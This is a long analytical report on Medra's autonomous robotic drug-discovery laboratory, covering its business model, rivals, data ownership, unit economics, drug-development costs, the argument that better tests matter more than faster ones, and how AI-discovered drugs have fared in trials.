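A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products with X-rays. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) gives a better idea of an ordinary night there than published results, which usually describe experiments that finished.

A-Lab can repeat its cycle of experiments about 100 times faster than a human researcher, but it still needs someone on call. Work stops when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and the robots can't always restart it themselves. If this happens at night, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, checks the cameras from bed and tries to solve the problem remotely.

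The laboratory has also struggled with equipment made for people. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Medra's arms should handle this kind of task well, but spills are harder. An arm might damage other samples while trying to clean up, and somebody would have to decide which experiments the spill had ruined.

Other faults don't stop the machines. At Ginkgo, plates that should have incubated for 20 hours sometimes stayed in for up to 30 because the laboratory was busy. The extra time could make one mixture appear better than another. From round 3, the system gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so it could account for the delays. This shows why Medra's process data could be valuable. ML001 may have the same problem when several customers need the same instrument.

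Mistakes in interpretation are even harder to detect. Unlike a jammed rack, a wrong conclusion doesn't trigger an alert, and it can look like a success until an expert checks it. In 2023, A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in 17 days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction.

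Smaller automated laboratories also need specialist staff. Sisson describes a $1 million system that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle for a project to reduce methane emissions. One automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. The team is small for the amount of data the system produces, but a drug company replacing technicians with robots would still need people who understand both the machines and the biology.

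Sisson also reports that Lila, one of the partners in Medra's case studies, says it used its AI to develop a therapy that engineers immune cells inside the body to attack cancer. Lila puts the cost at about 1 per cent of that of the leading effort. This too is a company case study, and it concerns Lila's own system rather than Medra's robots.

### Which results carry over to Medra?

Medra should be able to reproduce the software from these projects fairly easily. A language model can suggest ingredients, interpret results and plan another round whether a cart or a general-purpose arm moves the plate. Medra can also benefit as other developers' models improve. Ginkgo's automatic checks on reagents and volumes would be just as useful at ML001.

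The number of experiments is much less likely to carry over. Ginkgo and Molecule.one achieved their totals with equipment that handles tiny volumes in large batches. An arm with a single pipette would need 3,120 transfers to add ten ingredients to each of 312 wells. At ten seconds per transfer, one plate would take almost nine hours, and Ginkgo ran hundreds of plates. Medra's arms could approach Ginkgo's speed only by loading plates into the same kind of specialised dispenser. They would then do much the same job as the arms on Ginkgo's carts, and their ability to use ordinary pipettes would matter little.

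The case for robotic arms is stronger when work changes often or requires several instruments designed for human hands. Reprogramming fixed equipment for 20 samples may take longer than testing them manually, while an arm that can follow new instructions might start the same day. But neither Ginkgo nor Molecule.one tested this advantage. To demonstrate it, Medra would have to show how long its robots take to learn an unfamiliar protocol, how often they complete it and how closely their results match a technician's.

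All the successful loops also depended on results that software could score. Ginkgo measured brightness and cost, Molecule.one measured yield, and Genentech measured how tightly antibodies attached to their targets. Software can also score antibody binding, the first work at ML001. Genentech's results give Medra good reason to expect that AI can help its customers find stronger binders, but they don't show that Medra's robots will test them more accurately or cheaply than people do.

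Cell biology and gene editing will often be harder. A gene edit might make cells grow faster but damage their DNA, and a drug might stop a disease process but harm healthy cells. The mixed results at Chalmers came from yeast, which is much simpler than human tissue. For experiments with trade-offs like these, Medra's software will need several measurements and a way to weigh them against each other, and scientists will probably have to check its conclusions for some time.

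## How does Medra make money, and how does it compare with its rivals?

Medra sells the use of its robots. It can install them at a customer's site or run the customer's experiments remotely at ML001. Medra said in June 2026 that both options include the AI Experimentalist software, but it hasn't published a price for either.

A drug company that runs similar tests every week can keep a set of robot arms busy at its own site, and its samples never have to leave the building. A start-up with a few hundred samples would probably do better to send them to ML001 and pay only for that work.

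The main difference for Medra is who pays for idle machines. If a customer has bought or rented the arms in its own laboratory, Medra loses little when they sit idle. At ML001, Medra pays for the building, instruments and staff whether or not anyone has booked them.

### The comparison with TSMC

Lee compares Medra to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other companies to sell, so that chip designers don't need their own factories. Core Memory reports that Lee wants Medra to do the same for drug discovery companies, so that they can run experiments without building a laboratory. She also called Medra a "data foundry" in a February 2026 interview, according to TBPN Digest. In the chip industry, a foundry is a factory that makes chips to order.

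The comparison works well when it comes to customers' trust. TSMC doesn't sell its own chips, so customers can share their designs without helping a competitor. Medra likewise presents itself as a supplier to drug developers and hasn't announced any drugs of its own.

The comparison with TSMC works less well on cost. TSMC spends enormous sums developing a manufacturing process, and its customers design their chips to fit it. TSMC can then repeat the process on a huge scale, which pays for the factory. Medra instead fits its process to each customer. Lee's failed cell-culture boxes were closer to TSMC's approach.

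Without repetition, the cost of setting up an experiment becomes a serious problem. If a new protocol took $20,000 of staff and machine time to prepare, that would add $2 to the cost of each sample in a batch of 10,000, but $200 in a batch of 100. In *Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go*, Mahajan (2026) presents this as one of his main lessons from talking to people in the field, including Lee. He argues that robots can carry out most laboratory protocols, but that automating them often isn't worth it.

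Medra aims to lower the set-up cost by having its software agent do planning work that automation engineers would otherwise do. If that cut the $20,000 to $1,000, set-up would add only $10 per sample to the batch of 100. Medra hasn't said how much a typical set-up costs or how long it takes, though those figures probably matter more to the business than the number of arms.

### Who are the customers?

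Five organisations are known to have worked with Medra: Genentech, Addition Therapeutics, Lila Sciences, Cultivarium and DARPA. Only Genentech, which belongs to the Swiss company Roche, is a large drug developer. Cultivarium is a research organisation and Addition is a small biotechnology company, although SiliconANGLE counted both among the world's top biopharmaceutical companies. DARPA is funding research on Medra's platform rather than buying tests for a new drug. Medra has said it also works with other large drug companies, which it hasn't named.

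The Genentech agreement covers early drug discovery, according to Bloomberg Law. HLTH's *Medra Raises $52M, Partners With Genentech* (2025) reports that Medra will connect its platform to Genentech's machine-learning systems and its laboratory information management system, a database that tracks samples and results. This would create a closed loop in which Medra's robots test Genentech's predictions and the results feed back into Genentech's models.

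This would suit Genentech, which already uses software to choose antibodies and has tested them in conventional laboratories. It would also help Medra keep the customer, because Genentech would have to rebuild the connections if it changed supplier. Neither company has disclosed the agreement's value or length, or whether Genentech has promised a minimum amount of work.

It is also unclear how much Medra's customers pay. The projects at ML001 were still in closed beta in June 2026, and companies often charge beta users less, or nothing, in return for feedback. The only contract whose approximate size is known is the six-figure one that Medra's first customer signed.

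To serve these customers, Medra tripled its staff to 45 in the months before ML001 opened. Some of that hiring came before the laboratory could earn anything, so it doesn't show that sales tripled. It would be a better sign if Medra set up many more protocols without hiring at the same rate. If each new customer needs another engineer, Medra will have the costs of both a consultancy and a laboratory.

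### Who keeps the data?

According to Core Memory, customers own their experimental data and Medra keeps the process data, such as the pipette angle that worked best. Each project should therefore make Medra's robots a little better at the next one.

Many customers could accept this. Drug developers make their money from patents on molecules, and a competitor can't copy a molecule by knowing details such as the angle of a pipette. Small companies without a laboratory would have to share much the same information with any contract research organisation (a company that does laboratory or clinical work for a fee), so they have little to lose.

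But process data and results are hard to separate. Medra can tell that a pipette angle worked well only from the experiment's result. At its launch in September 2025, Medra said its reasoning models analysed process data alongside information from electronic laboratory notebooks, which can contain a company's most sensitive work. Even a record of timings and temperatures might reveal what kind of drug a customer is developing.

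Customers may also regard their methods as trade secrets. A company might spend six months at ML001 finding out how to stop a difficult protein from clumping. If a competitor arrived a month later with a similar protein, Medra's robots might already be able to use the same method, and the first company would have paid for work that helped its competitor. A large customer such as Genentech could insist that Medra keep some methods private or delay using them for other customers, but every exception would leave Medra with less to learn from. Medra hasn't said whether it offers such exceptions, or whether the same terms apply to robots at a customer's own site.

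The value of the process data also depends on how much of it Medra can reuse in other jobs. More than 85 per cent of customers ask for something Medra has never done, which suggests that few of them can use an earlier protocol unchanged. But a new protocol may consist mostly of familiar actions. If it has 12 steps and the robots have already learned ten of them, Medra has to work out only two.

Lessons about handling equipment should carry over better than lessons about biology. A robotic arm that has learned to balance a centrifuge can do so for antibodies, yeast or DNA. But vigorous mixing that may have fixed one customer's antibody test could kill the delicate cells in another's. Medra could settle much of this question by publishing how long its tenth and hundredth protocols took to set up. If the time hardly fell, the process data would be of little use.

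### What does the $52 million have to pay for?

The $52 million comes to about $520,000 for each of the roughly 100 robotic arms. General-purpose industrial arms usually sell for tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the money has to cover the instruments beside them, the building, supplies, software and staff. According to TBPN Digest, Medra doesn't plan to spend the money on custom hardware or on training its own foundation models, the large general models that other AI systems build on, which should save it a great deal.

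Staff are likely to be one of Medra's largest costs. If each of its 45 employees cost $300,000 a year, including benefits and taxes, the total would be $13.5 million a year. The whole $52 million round would then cover less than four years of staff, with nothing left for the laboratory. Medra will need substantial revenue or another round of investment within a few years, and sooner if it keeps hiring.

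Whether Medra can earn that revenue depends heavily on how busy the arms are. Most of a laboratory's costs stay the same when machines are idle, so each sample costs less as use rises. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that ML001 has 100 arms and costs $20 million a year to run, excluding reagents, and that each sample needs 15 minutes of arm time.

| Share of all hours in use | Cost per hour of arm time | Cost per sample |
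|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | $114 | $29 |
| 40% | $57 | $14 |
| 80% | $29 | $7 |

A technician who cost $60 an hour and worked at the same speed would cost $15 per sample. On these assumptions, the arms would have to be busy for 38 per cent of all hours to match that cost, or 76 per cent if they worked half as fast. A 40-hour week covers 24 per cent of all hours, so ML001 would have to run well into the night. It would also need enough customers to fill the time, and in April five had experiments scheduled.

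The real numbers could be much better or worse. Medra hasn't disclosed its revenue, cost per sample or how many hours its robot arms run, so outsiders can't tell whether ML001 makes or loses money on each experiment. It would also help to know how many customers return after their first project, because a second should need less set-up.

### How do the rivals compare?

When it announced the Series A, Medra said that its alternatives tended to offer either industrial automation without much machine learning or AI software without robots. That was already out of date, because Lila Sciences had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to combine the two. Several other companies now combine them too.

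| Company | Money raised | Date | Product | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medra | $52 million ($63 million in total) | December 2025 | General-purpose arms that use ordinary instruments, with software to plan experiments | Installs robots at customers' sites or runs experiments at ML001 |
| Lila Sciences | $350 million Series A ($550 million in total) | September–October 2025 | Scientific AI models linked to large robotic laboratories | Sells access to its platform, or carries out whole research projects |
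| Warp Sciences | $215 million | October 2026 | Robotic chemistry for making variations of promising molecules | Works as a contract research organisation |
| Automata | $45 million Series C | January 2026 | Laboratory automation and software for closed-loop experiments | Installs systems in customers' laboratories |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | About $1.6 billion on joining the stock market | September 2021 | Laboratories built from movable robotic carts | Builds laboratories for customers and runs experiments in its own |

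The sums aren't directly comparable. Ginkgo raised its money mainly to engineer microbes for other companies, and only later made automated laboratories a large part of its business. Automata's investors include Danaher, a major maker of laboratory equipment, according to BioWorld's *Automata secures $45M in series C raise* (2026). If Danaher introduces Automata to its customers, that may be worth more to Automata than the money.

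Lila is by far the best funded of Medra's private competitors. Its investors include Nvidia's venture arm, and its last completed round valued it at more than $1.3 billion, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company hoped to raise about $2 billion more, which would bring its total funding to about 40 times Medra's. The table leaves out this round because it is not confirmed to have closed.

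Lila continues to attract large partners. On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced that it would commit up to $100 million to Discovery Labs, according to Newsroom America. The programme pairs Amazon's researchers with Lila's AI and robotic laboratories to look for new coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials. Lila won't necessarily receive $100 million, but the announcement shows that customers outside medicine will pay for this kind of research.

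Lila also planned to open a 200,000-square-foot laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. That is more than five times the size of Medra's ML001. If the lab opened on time, Medra's claim to have the largest autonomous lab in the United States is no longer true by floor space.

Lila has been Medra's partner as well as its rival, and Catalio Capital Management has invested in both companies. The partnership makes sense if Lila needed flexible robots before its own laboratories were ready. But Lila's Catalyst service, which lets customers run experiments on its platform, now competes closely with Medra's offering at ML001. Lila may need Medra less as its laboratories grow.

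The two companies differ more in how they hope to profit from discoveries. Lila has a second service, Creation, in which it runs a research project from start to finish and delivers tested molecules or materials. Sacra expects Lila to sometimes take a share of the intellectual property or a stake in a new company. One successful drug could earn Lila far more than laboratory fees, but drug developers may hesitate to share their plans with a company that could start a competitor. Medra gives up most of that potential profit to be a more neutral supplier.

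Warp competes less directly with Medra. It plans to make new versions of molecules that already show promise, while Medra's first work at ML001 was testing antibodies, so a drug developer could use both companies. Former engineering leaders from OpenAI and Meta founded Warp with medicinal chemists, according to *Warp Sciences bets robotics can onshore drug discovery* (O'Shei, 2026).

Medra also competes with established instrument makers. Bruker, for example, launched an open platform in February 2026 that combines robots, instruments and AI from different suppliers. Large drug companies already buy from Bruker and have approved it as a supplier. Medra's arms have an advantage with older equipment that has no computer connection, but that advantage will shrink if manufacturers add connections to their new models.

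AI companies may become competitors too. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had set up a biology laboratory. The company wants its Claude models to direct robotic equipment with little human help, according to BriefTea's summary of the story, *Your next medicine could come from AI*. Anthropic plans to stop short of clinical trials to avoid competing directly with drug companies, so it would work in the same early stages as Medra.

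Anthropic could easily outspend Medra on software, though Medra can use other developers' models instead of training its own. Medra's robots and process data should be harder to replace. Anthropic already works with Automata on error recovery, and it might become a Medra customer if it needs more laboratory capacity than it wants to build.

### Could American robots replace Chinese laboratories?

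American drug developers have long sent laboratory work to China, where skilled chemists and biologists cost less. Lee argues that the United States should rebuild this capacity at home for national security. She grew up in Taiwan as chip manufacturing made the island strategically important. She told Core Memory that the United States would be in trouble in a crisis if all its antibiotics came from abroad.

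The antibiotics are a poor example for Medra, because ML001 tests possible drugs and doesn't manufacture them, so it couldn't relieve a shortage of penicillin. Her argument is better for know-how. Core Memory reports that Chinese scientists and technicians have more practical knowledge of making drugs than any American laboratory. A company that records how experiments work could help the United States catch up, although Chinese laboratories also use robots and can collect the same kind of data.

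The BIOSECURE Act gives American laboratories some help. Congress passed it in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It restricts the use of federal money in three ways once the rules take effect:

- Federal agencies can't buy biotechnology equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", a foreign company that the government has listed as a security risk.
- Agencies can't sign a contract with a company that would use a listed company's equipment or services to carry it out.
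- Organisations can't spend federal grants or loans on a listed company's equipment or services.

An earlier draft named the Chinese contract research company WuXi AppTec, but the final law has the government draw up the list. The law also gives some existing contracts a five-year transition.

The law does not ban private companies from hiring Chinese laboratories with their own money. A start-up with only private investors can still hire even a listed company. The law's direct effect on early drug discovery may therefore be fairly small. Its indirect effect could be larger, since a developer that hopes to win federal contracts later may avoid a supplier it would have to replace. O'Shei says American biotechnology companies already feel pressure to bring chemical work home.

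Customers will still compare prices. O'Shei argues that Warp's main challenge is to make molecules as cheaply as overseas chemists working by hand, and that human intervention quickly reduces the savings from robots. For example, if an American robot could do a test for $80, but one test in five needed a person to step in at a cost of $150 each time, the average cost would rise to $110, more than a Chinese laboratory charging $100. Medra faces the same problem with its assays, so the reliability of its robotic arms will affect its prices as well as its results.

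Being close to American customers gives American laboratories one advantage that doesn't depend on wages. A customer in San Francisco can deliver samples to ML001 the same day, while shipping them to China may take a week or more. If a test takes only two days, the quicker delivery could save more time than using faster robots to run it.

### Why have earlier automation businesses struggled?

Companies have rented out robotic laboratories over the internet for more than a decade, but these haven't replaced ordinary laboratories. When The Guardian took a virtual tour of one company, Emerald Cloud Lab, it had more than 100 pieces of equipment in a 15,000-square-foot building near San Francisco. Scientists sent in experiments from around the world, and the instruments ran day and night. A few staff followed instructions on screens and loaded the samples and reagents. Medra wants its robotic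 arms to take over much of that loading, which could reduce labour costs if they do it reliably.

The drug developer Eli Lilly backed Strateos, which grew out of a company called Transcriptic. Lilly designed a robotic laboratory in San Diego as part of a $90 million expansion there, and Strateos opened it to outside users through its software, according to Journal for Clinical Studies' *Lilly launches new robotic laboratory* (2024). This spared Strateos much of the cost of building a laboratory, but it still had to persuade other scientists to change how they worked. Sacra reports that Strateos also sells software for controlling laboratories that customers own. Selling software is safer in one respect, because the customer pays for the machines when they are idle.

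Zymergen shows that filling a laboratory with work isn't enough either. The California company used robots and machine learning to engineer microbes that could make new materials, and it raised about $500 million when it went public in April 2021. Four months later, it said its first product, a film for foldable screens, would bring in no revenue that year. Its shares fell by about three-quarters in a day, and Ginkgo bought the company in 2022. Zymergen's robots could run huge numbers of experiments, but the company depended on selling the resulting products.

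Medra has avoided that risk because customers pay for experiments whether or not they lead to a successful drug. It is more exposed to the problems of the remote laboratories, which had to win over scientists and keep expensive equipment busy. Its arms may help with both if they can run a customer's existing protocol on familiar instruments, because scientists would have less to change. But customers who can do the work themselves will pay Medra only if it is cheaper, faster or more reliable than their own staff.

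## Would faster experiments produce more medicines?

When Medra announced its Series A, Lee said that its closed loop would let drug companies run far more experiments and "advance therapies with a higher probability of success". Armaan Ali of Human Capital, which led the round, also predicted a higher chance of clinical success. Speed alone doesn't raise that chance, because the same share of antibodies could fail in patients even if a laboratory tested them ten times faster.

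### How much does a new drug cost?

Medra's figure of more than $2 billion per drug is towards the top of the published range. Simoens and Huys (2021) reviewed earlier studies in *R&D Costs of New Medicines* and found estimates from $944 million to $2.83 billion in 2019 prices. One of the best-known estimates, by DiMasi and colleagues, is $2.56 billion, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*.

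Two newer estimates are much lower. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average at $879 million in 2018 dollars. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates a mean of $1.31 billion and a median of $708 million for drugs approved in 2019. The mean is almost twice the median because a few drugs cost far more than the rest.

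The totals depend heavily on what researchers count. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a company spends $173 million in cash on one successful drug, or $516 million including the money it loses on failed candidates. The rest of the $879 million is the cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which the researchers set at 11 per cent a year. They took trial costs from contracts that drug companies had negotiated, whereas most earlier studies relied on totals reported by manufacturers. The average also varied by type of drug, from $379 million for infections to $1.2 billion for cancer and nearly $1.8 billion for pain and anaesthesia.

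Medra's estimate of 10 to 15 years is easier to support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given the same range, according to *Mixture models for gene expression experiments with two species*. The stages that Sertkaya and colleagues measured add up to 9.8 years, starting with the nonclinical stage, the laboratory and animal work that comes before trials. Finding a target and a promising molecule can add several years.

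### Where do the time, money and failures fall?

Most of the time and money in drug development goes on stages after the slow early research that Medra blamed. The table applies Sertkaya and colleagues' averages to 1,000 candidates entering the nonclinical stage. The last column divides the cost of each stage by a candidate's chance of approval from that point, so it includes spending on candidates that fail.

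| Stage | Months until the next stage | Share that advance | Candidates left | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonclinical | 31.2 | 68.0% | 680 | $139 million |
| Phase 1 | 16.6 | 60.2% | 409 | $57 million |
| Phase 2 | 27.2 | 35.9% | 147 | $101 million |
| Phase 3 | 25.9 | 65.5% | 96 | $154 million |
| Regulator's review | 16.2 | 88.3% | 85 | – |

The regulator's review and studies after approval account for the remaining $65 million or so.

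The nonclinical stage takes 27 per cent of the time and cash spent developing a drug. Its share of the cost rises to 40 per cent once the cost of capital is included, because investors wait longest for a return on the money they spend first. With capital costing 11 per cent a year, each dollar spent in this stage costs about $2.54 by the time the drug wins approval.

The nonclinical share of the cost is less certain than the rest. Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on it, so they assumed that nonclinical work costs 44.6 per cent as much as trials, a ratio from DiMasi's older study. Simoens and Huys found that trials make up 50 to 58 per cent of the total cost, which leaves at most half for everything else.

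Of the 915 candidates that fail, 320 do so before trials begin and 595 after. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate. A candidate can attach tightly to its target and cause no harm in Phase 1, then fail to help patients in Phase 2 because the target has little to do with the disease. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of approval even lower, below 1 per cent, for products still in research, since most never become serious candidates.

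### What would a faster discovery stage save?

If robots halved both the length and the cost of the nonclinical stage, a drug would reach the market in 8.5 years instead of 9.8, or 13 per cent sooner. The cash cost per approved drug, including the cost of failures, would fall by $70 million, or 13.5 per cent. Including the cost of capital, the saving would be about $190 million, or 22 per cent. A company with a fixed cash budget could develop about 16 per cent more medicines.

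These would be large gains for an industry that spends so much, but they probably overstate what Medra could do. The nonclinical stage includes animal studies, and none of the work reported at ML001 involves animals. Faster work also wouldn't necessarily be cheaper. If the robots halved the time but companies spent the same amount, the only saving would be about $25 million in capital costs, or 3 per cent.

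Medra promises a higher success rate as well as faster experiments, and the higher success rate would be worth more but is harder to achieve. If half of candidates passed Phase 2, rather than 36 per cent, and nothing else changed, 1,000 candidates would yield 118 medicines instead of 85. The cost of each medicine would fall by about $177 million, or 20 per cent, nearly as much as if all nonclinical work took half the time and money.

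Companies are also using AI to speed up trials, which take up more of the time. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated in 2026 that a software agent could shorten a cancer drug's development by about ten weeks and cut operating costs by up to $5.6 million in late-stage trials. According to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials*, the centre applied a monitoring agent from Medable to one cancer programme in Phases 2 and 3. The estimated savings came from fewer visits to trial sites, faster enrolment and quicker completion of the data.

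Ten weeks is only about 3 per cent of the six years that a cancer drug takes to get from the start of Phase 2 to the regulator, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. The cost saving is larger, at up to 11 per cent of what a company typically spends on those two phases. But the Tufts figures come from a model that combines actual use with industry benchmarks, not from a comparison of trials with and without the agent. People would also have to check the agent's work, and researchers would still have to wait for a disease to progress to see whether a drug slows it.

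### Why can a better test matter more than a faster laboratory?

Laboratories have become much faster before without producing cheaper drugs. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, note that chemists in the 1980s and 1990s learned to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and that automated screening has cut the cost of testing molecules tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. This trend is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

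Scannell and Bosley suggest that tests became faster but worse at identifying drugs that would work. They measure a test's "predictive validity" as the correlation between drugs' laboratory results and their effects in patients, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a test score and a true value, and the laboratory advances those that score above a threshold. Testing more candidates allows a higher threshold. They calculated what share of the advanced candidates would be good drugs. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between test score and true value by 0.1 increased that share more than testing ten times as many candidates.

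A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose a laboratory tests *N* candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If test scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is *r*, then:

*Expected benefit of the pick* = *r* × *M*(*N*)

*M*(*N*) is the average highest score among *N* candidates, measured in standard deviations above the mean. It is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates and 3.85 for 10,000. The chosen candidate's high score reflects both real quality and luck, and *r* determines how much of that score carries over to patients.

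| Correlation with benefit | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | **1.62** | **1.93** |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | **1.94** | 2.31 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.62 to 1.93. Improving the test so that the correlation rises to 0.6 gives about the same benefit, 1.94, with only 1,000 candidates.

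Testing more candidates helps more when the test is already good. Testing ten times as many adds only 0.12 to the expected benefit at a correlation of 0.2, but adds 0.49 at 0.8, where it helps more than raising the correlation by 0.1 would. Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern in their own model and concluded that companies should improve a test before speeding it up.

ML001's first experiments measured how well antibodies bind. When biologists already know that blocking a protein helps patients, an antibody that binds to it more tightly may well be a better drug, so testing more antibodies makes sense. But if the protein turns out to be irrelevant to the disease, testing a million antibodies instead of a hundred won't produce a drug that works.

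### Has predictive validity really fallen?

Scannell and Bosley argue that when a test predicts patients' results well, it leads to effective drugs and is then no longer needed, so researchers move on to diseases for which they have only poor tests. They also think companies became too fond of simple tests on isolated molecules. Managers can easily count how many molecules a laboratory screens, but they can only guess how well its results will predict those in patients.

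Their calculations show that a fall in validity could have cancelled out the gains in speed, but not that it did. Measuring validity precisely would mean testing many candidate drugs in people, including ones that looked bad in the laboratory, so even experts can only make educated guesses. Other changes could also have raised costs. For example, new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good existing ones, which Scannell has called the "better than the Beatles" problem.

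The increase in drug approvals from about 2012 does fit Scannell and Bosley's explanation. They attribute the increase to better tests for certain cancers and rare diseases with simple genetic causes. In these diseases, a test on a single molecule can come close to capturing what is wrong in the patient.

### Could cheap experiments pay for better tests?

Medra has a good reply to this argument, which is that a laboratory doesn't have to use its extra capacity for more candidates. Besides producing data to train AI models, it could run more realistic assays, repeat tests more often, or look for safety problems earlier.

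In the worked example, testing 1,000 candidates with a correlation of 0.6 is about as good as testing 10,000 with a correlation of 0.5, so a laboratory could pay up to ten times as much per test for the higher correlation. It might, for instance, replace a binding assay with a more realistic one that measures whether an antibody changes the behaviour of cells from patients. If robots made such assays much cheaper, companies could use them on hundreds of candidates instead of a handful.

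Replicates help when a test is noisy. Suppose random error causes half the variation in a test's readings, and that without this error their correlation with benefit would be 0.7. A single reading then has a correlation of 0.49 with benefit, while the average of four readings has a correlation of 0.63. A laboratory with 4,000 wells could test 4,000 candidates once each, for an expected benefit of about 1.79, or 1,000 candidates four times each, for 2.03. But no number of replicates could raise the correlation above 0.7, because averaging reduces only random error and doesn't make the test more realistic.

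Earlier safety tests could save money as well as protect volunteers. A candidate that fails in Phase 2 has cost about $28 million in clinical trials alone, based on Sertkaya and colleagues' averages. Safety tests also add information that a binding assay can't. Scannell and Bosley found that combining tests works best when each measures something different, and that adding a test that mostly repeats an earlier one can make decisions worse.

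However, extra tests can't fully replace a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6, needed 70 candidates to find one good drug and let through a larger share of bad candidates.

Medra has reported little of this at ML001 so far. Some of its work on cells may be more realistic than a binding assay, and its job advertisement mentions independent confirmation of antibody results. But Medra hasn't described any safety testing at ML001 or assays on patients' tissue, and it hasn't said how many replicates its robots normally run.

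ML001 could also help measure predictive validity. Scannell and Bosley recommend running standard sets of known drugs through different tests to see which tests best predict the results in patients. Someone would have to fund this work, but it would be repetitive and involve many instruments, which should suit Medra's robots.

### How have AI-discovered drugs done in trials?

No AI-discovered drug has yet won approval. Kahn (2026), in *Perceptic, a startup automating drug discovery end-to-end for Big Pharma*, reported in May that none had, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* still listed none when its editors last checked on 18 November. Three candidates have reached the last stages:

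| Candidate | Disease | Role of software | Progress | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Plaque psoriasis | Physics simulations and machine learning helped assess more than 13,000 compounds | Phase 3 complete; under review in the US and Europe | FDA decision due in mid-March 2027 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Generative AI proposed the target and the molecule | Phase 3 began dosing in September 2026 | About October 2029 |
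| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts in the body | Phase 3 began dosing in January 2026 | Late 2028 to early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has by far the strongest results. In its two main trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. It also beat deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2, by clearing the skin completely in 36.5 per cent of patients compared with 13.9 per cent (Campbell, *EADV 2026*, 2026). The most common side effects were colds, other respiratory infections and acne (AJMC, 2025). The FDA is giving the application a priority review (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

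Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is debatable. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* describes its design as AI-driven, but Extrapolations links the drug to a physics-based platform from the software company Schrödinger. That platform uses the forces between atoms to calculate how strongly a molecule should bind, rather than learning this from examples. Peter Tummino, head of research at Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

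The drug is good evidence that computers can help design better molecules, but weaker evidence that they can find new ways to treat disease. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, notes that biologists had already validated TYK2 as a target. Scannell and Bosley would expect a faster search to help in that situation. Most of the time, however, comes after discovery. The modelling began around 2016 and Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so an approval in March 2027 would come after about 11 years. Halving the discovery time would have saved only two of those years.

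Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can discover a new treatment because, according to a lead investigator, nobody had linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis before. In a 12-week Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients, split between several groups, so a few unusual results could have changed the averages a lot. The Phase 3 trial will follow about 320 patients in China for a year, which should give a much clearer answer.

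GB-0895 is closest to the antibody work at ML001. Generate says it used AI to make the antibody bind very tightly to TSLP, a protein involved in asthma, and last long enough for one injection every six months. Tezepelumab, an antibody already on the market, blocks the same protein, so the target is again a fairly low-risk choice. The two Phase 3 trials will enrol 786 people each and could show whether an antibody that binds better and lasts longer makes a useful medicine.

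Other candidates have failed for reasons that faster screening might not have fixed:

- **DSP-1181:** Exscientia's drug was the first designed with AI to enter human trials, in January 2020. The company dropped it two years later.
- **BEN-2293:** BenevolentAI's drug missed its efficacy goals in April 2023.
- **SGR-2921:** Schrödinger stopped work on this cancer drug in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.
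- **VRG50635:** Verge Genomics used AI to identify this candidate for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but it didn't get past an early trial.

The first three cases come from IntuitionLabs, and the fourth from *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Most conventional candidates fail too, so four failures are weak evidence of whether AI drugs do better or worse. Schrödinger's record is more informative because its software helped design both zasocitinib and SGR-2921. A method that predicts well how a molecule binds can still fail to predict its effects in a patient.

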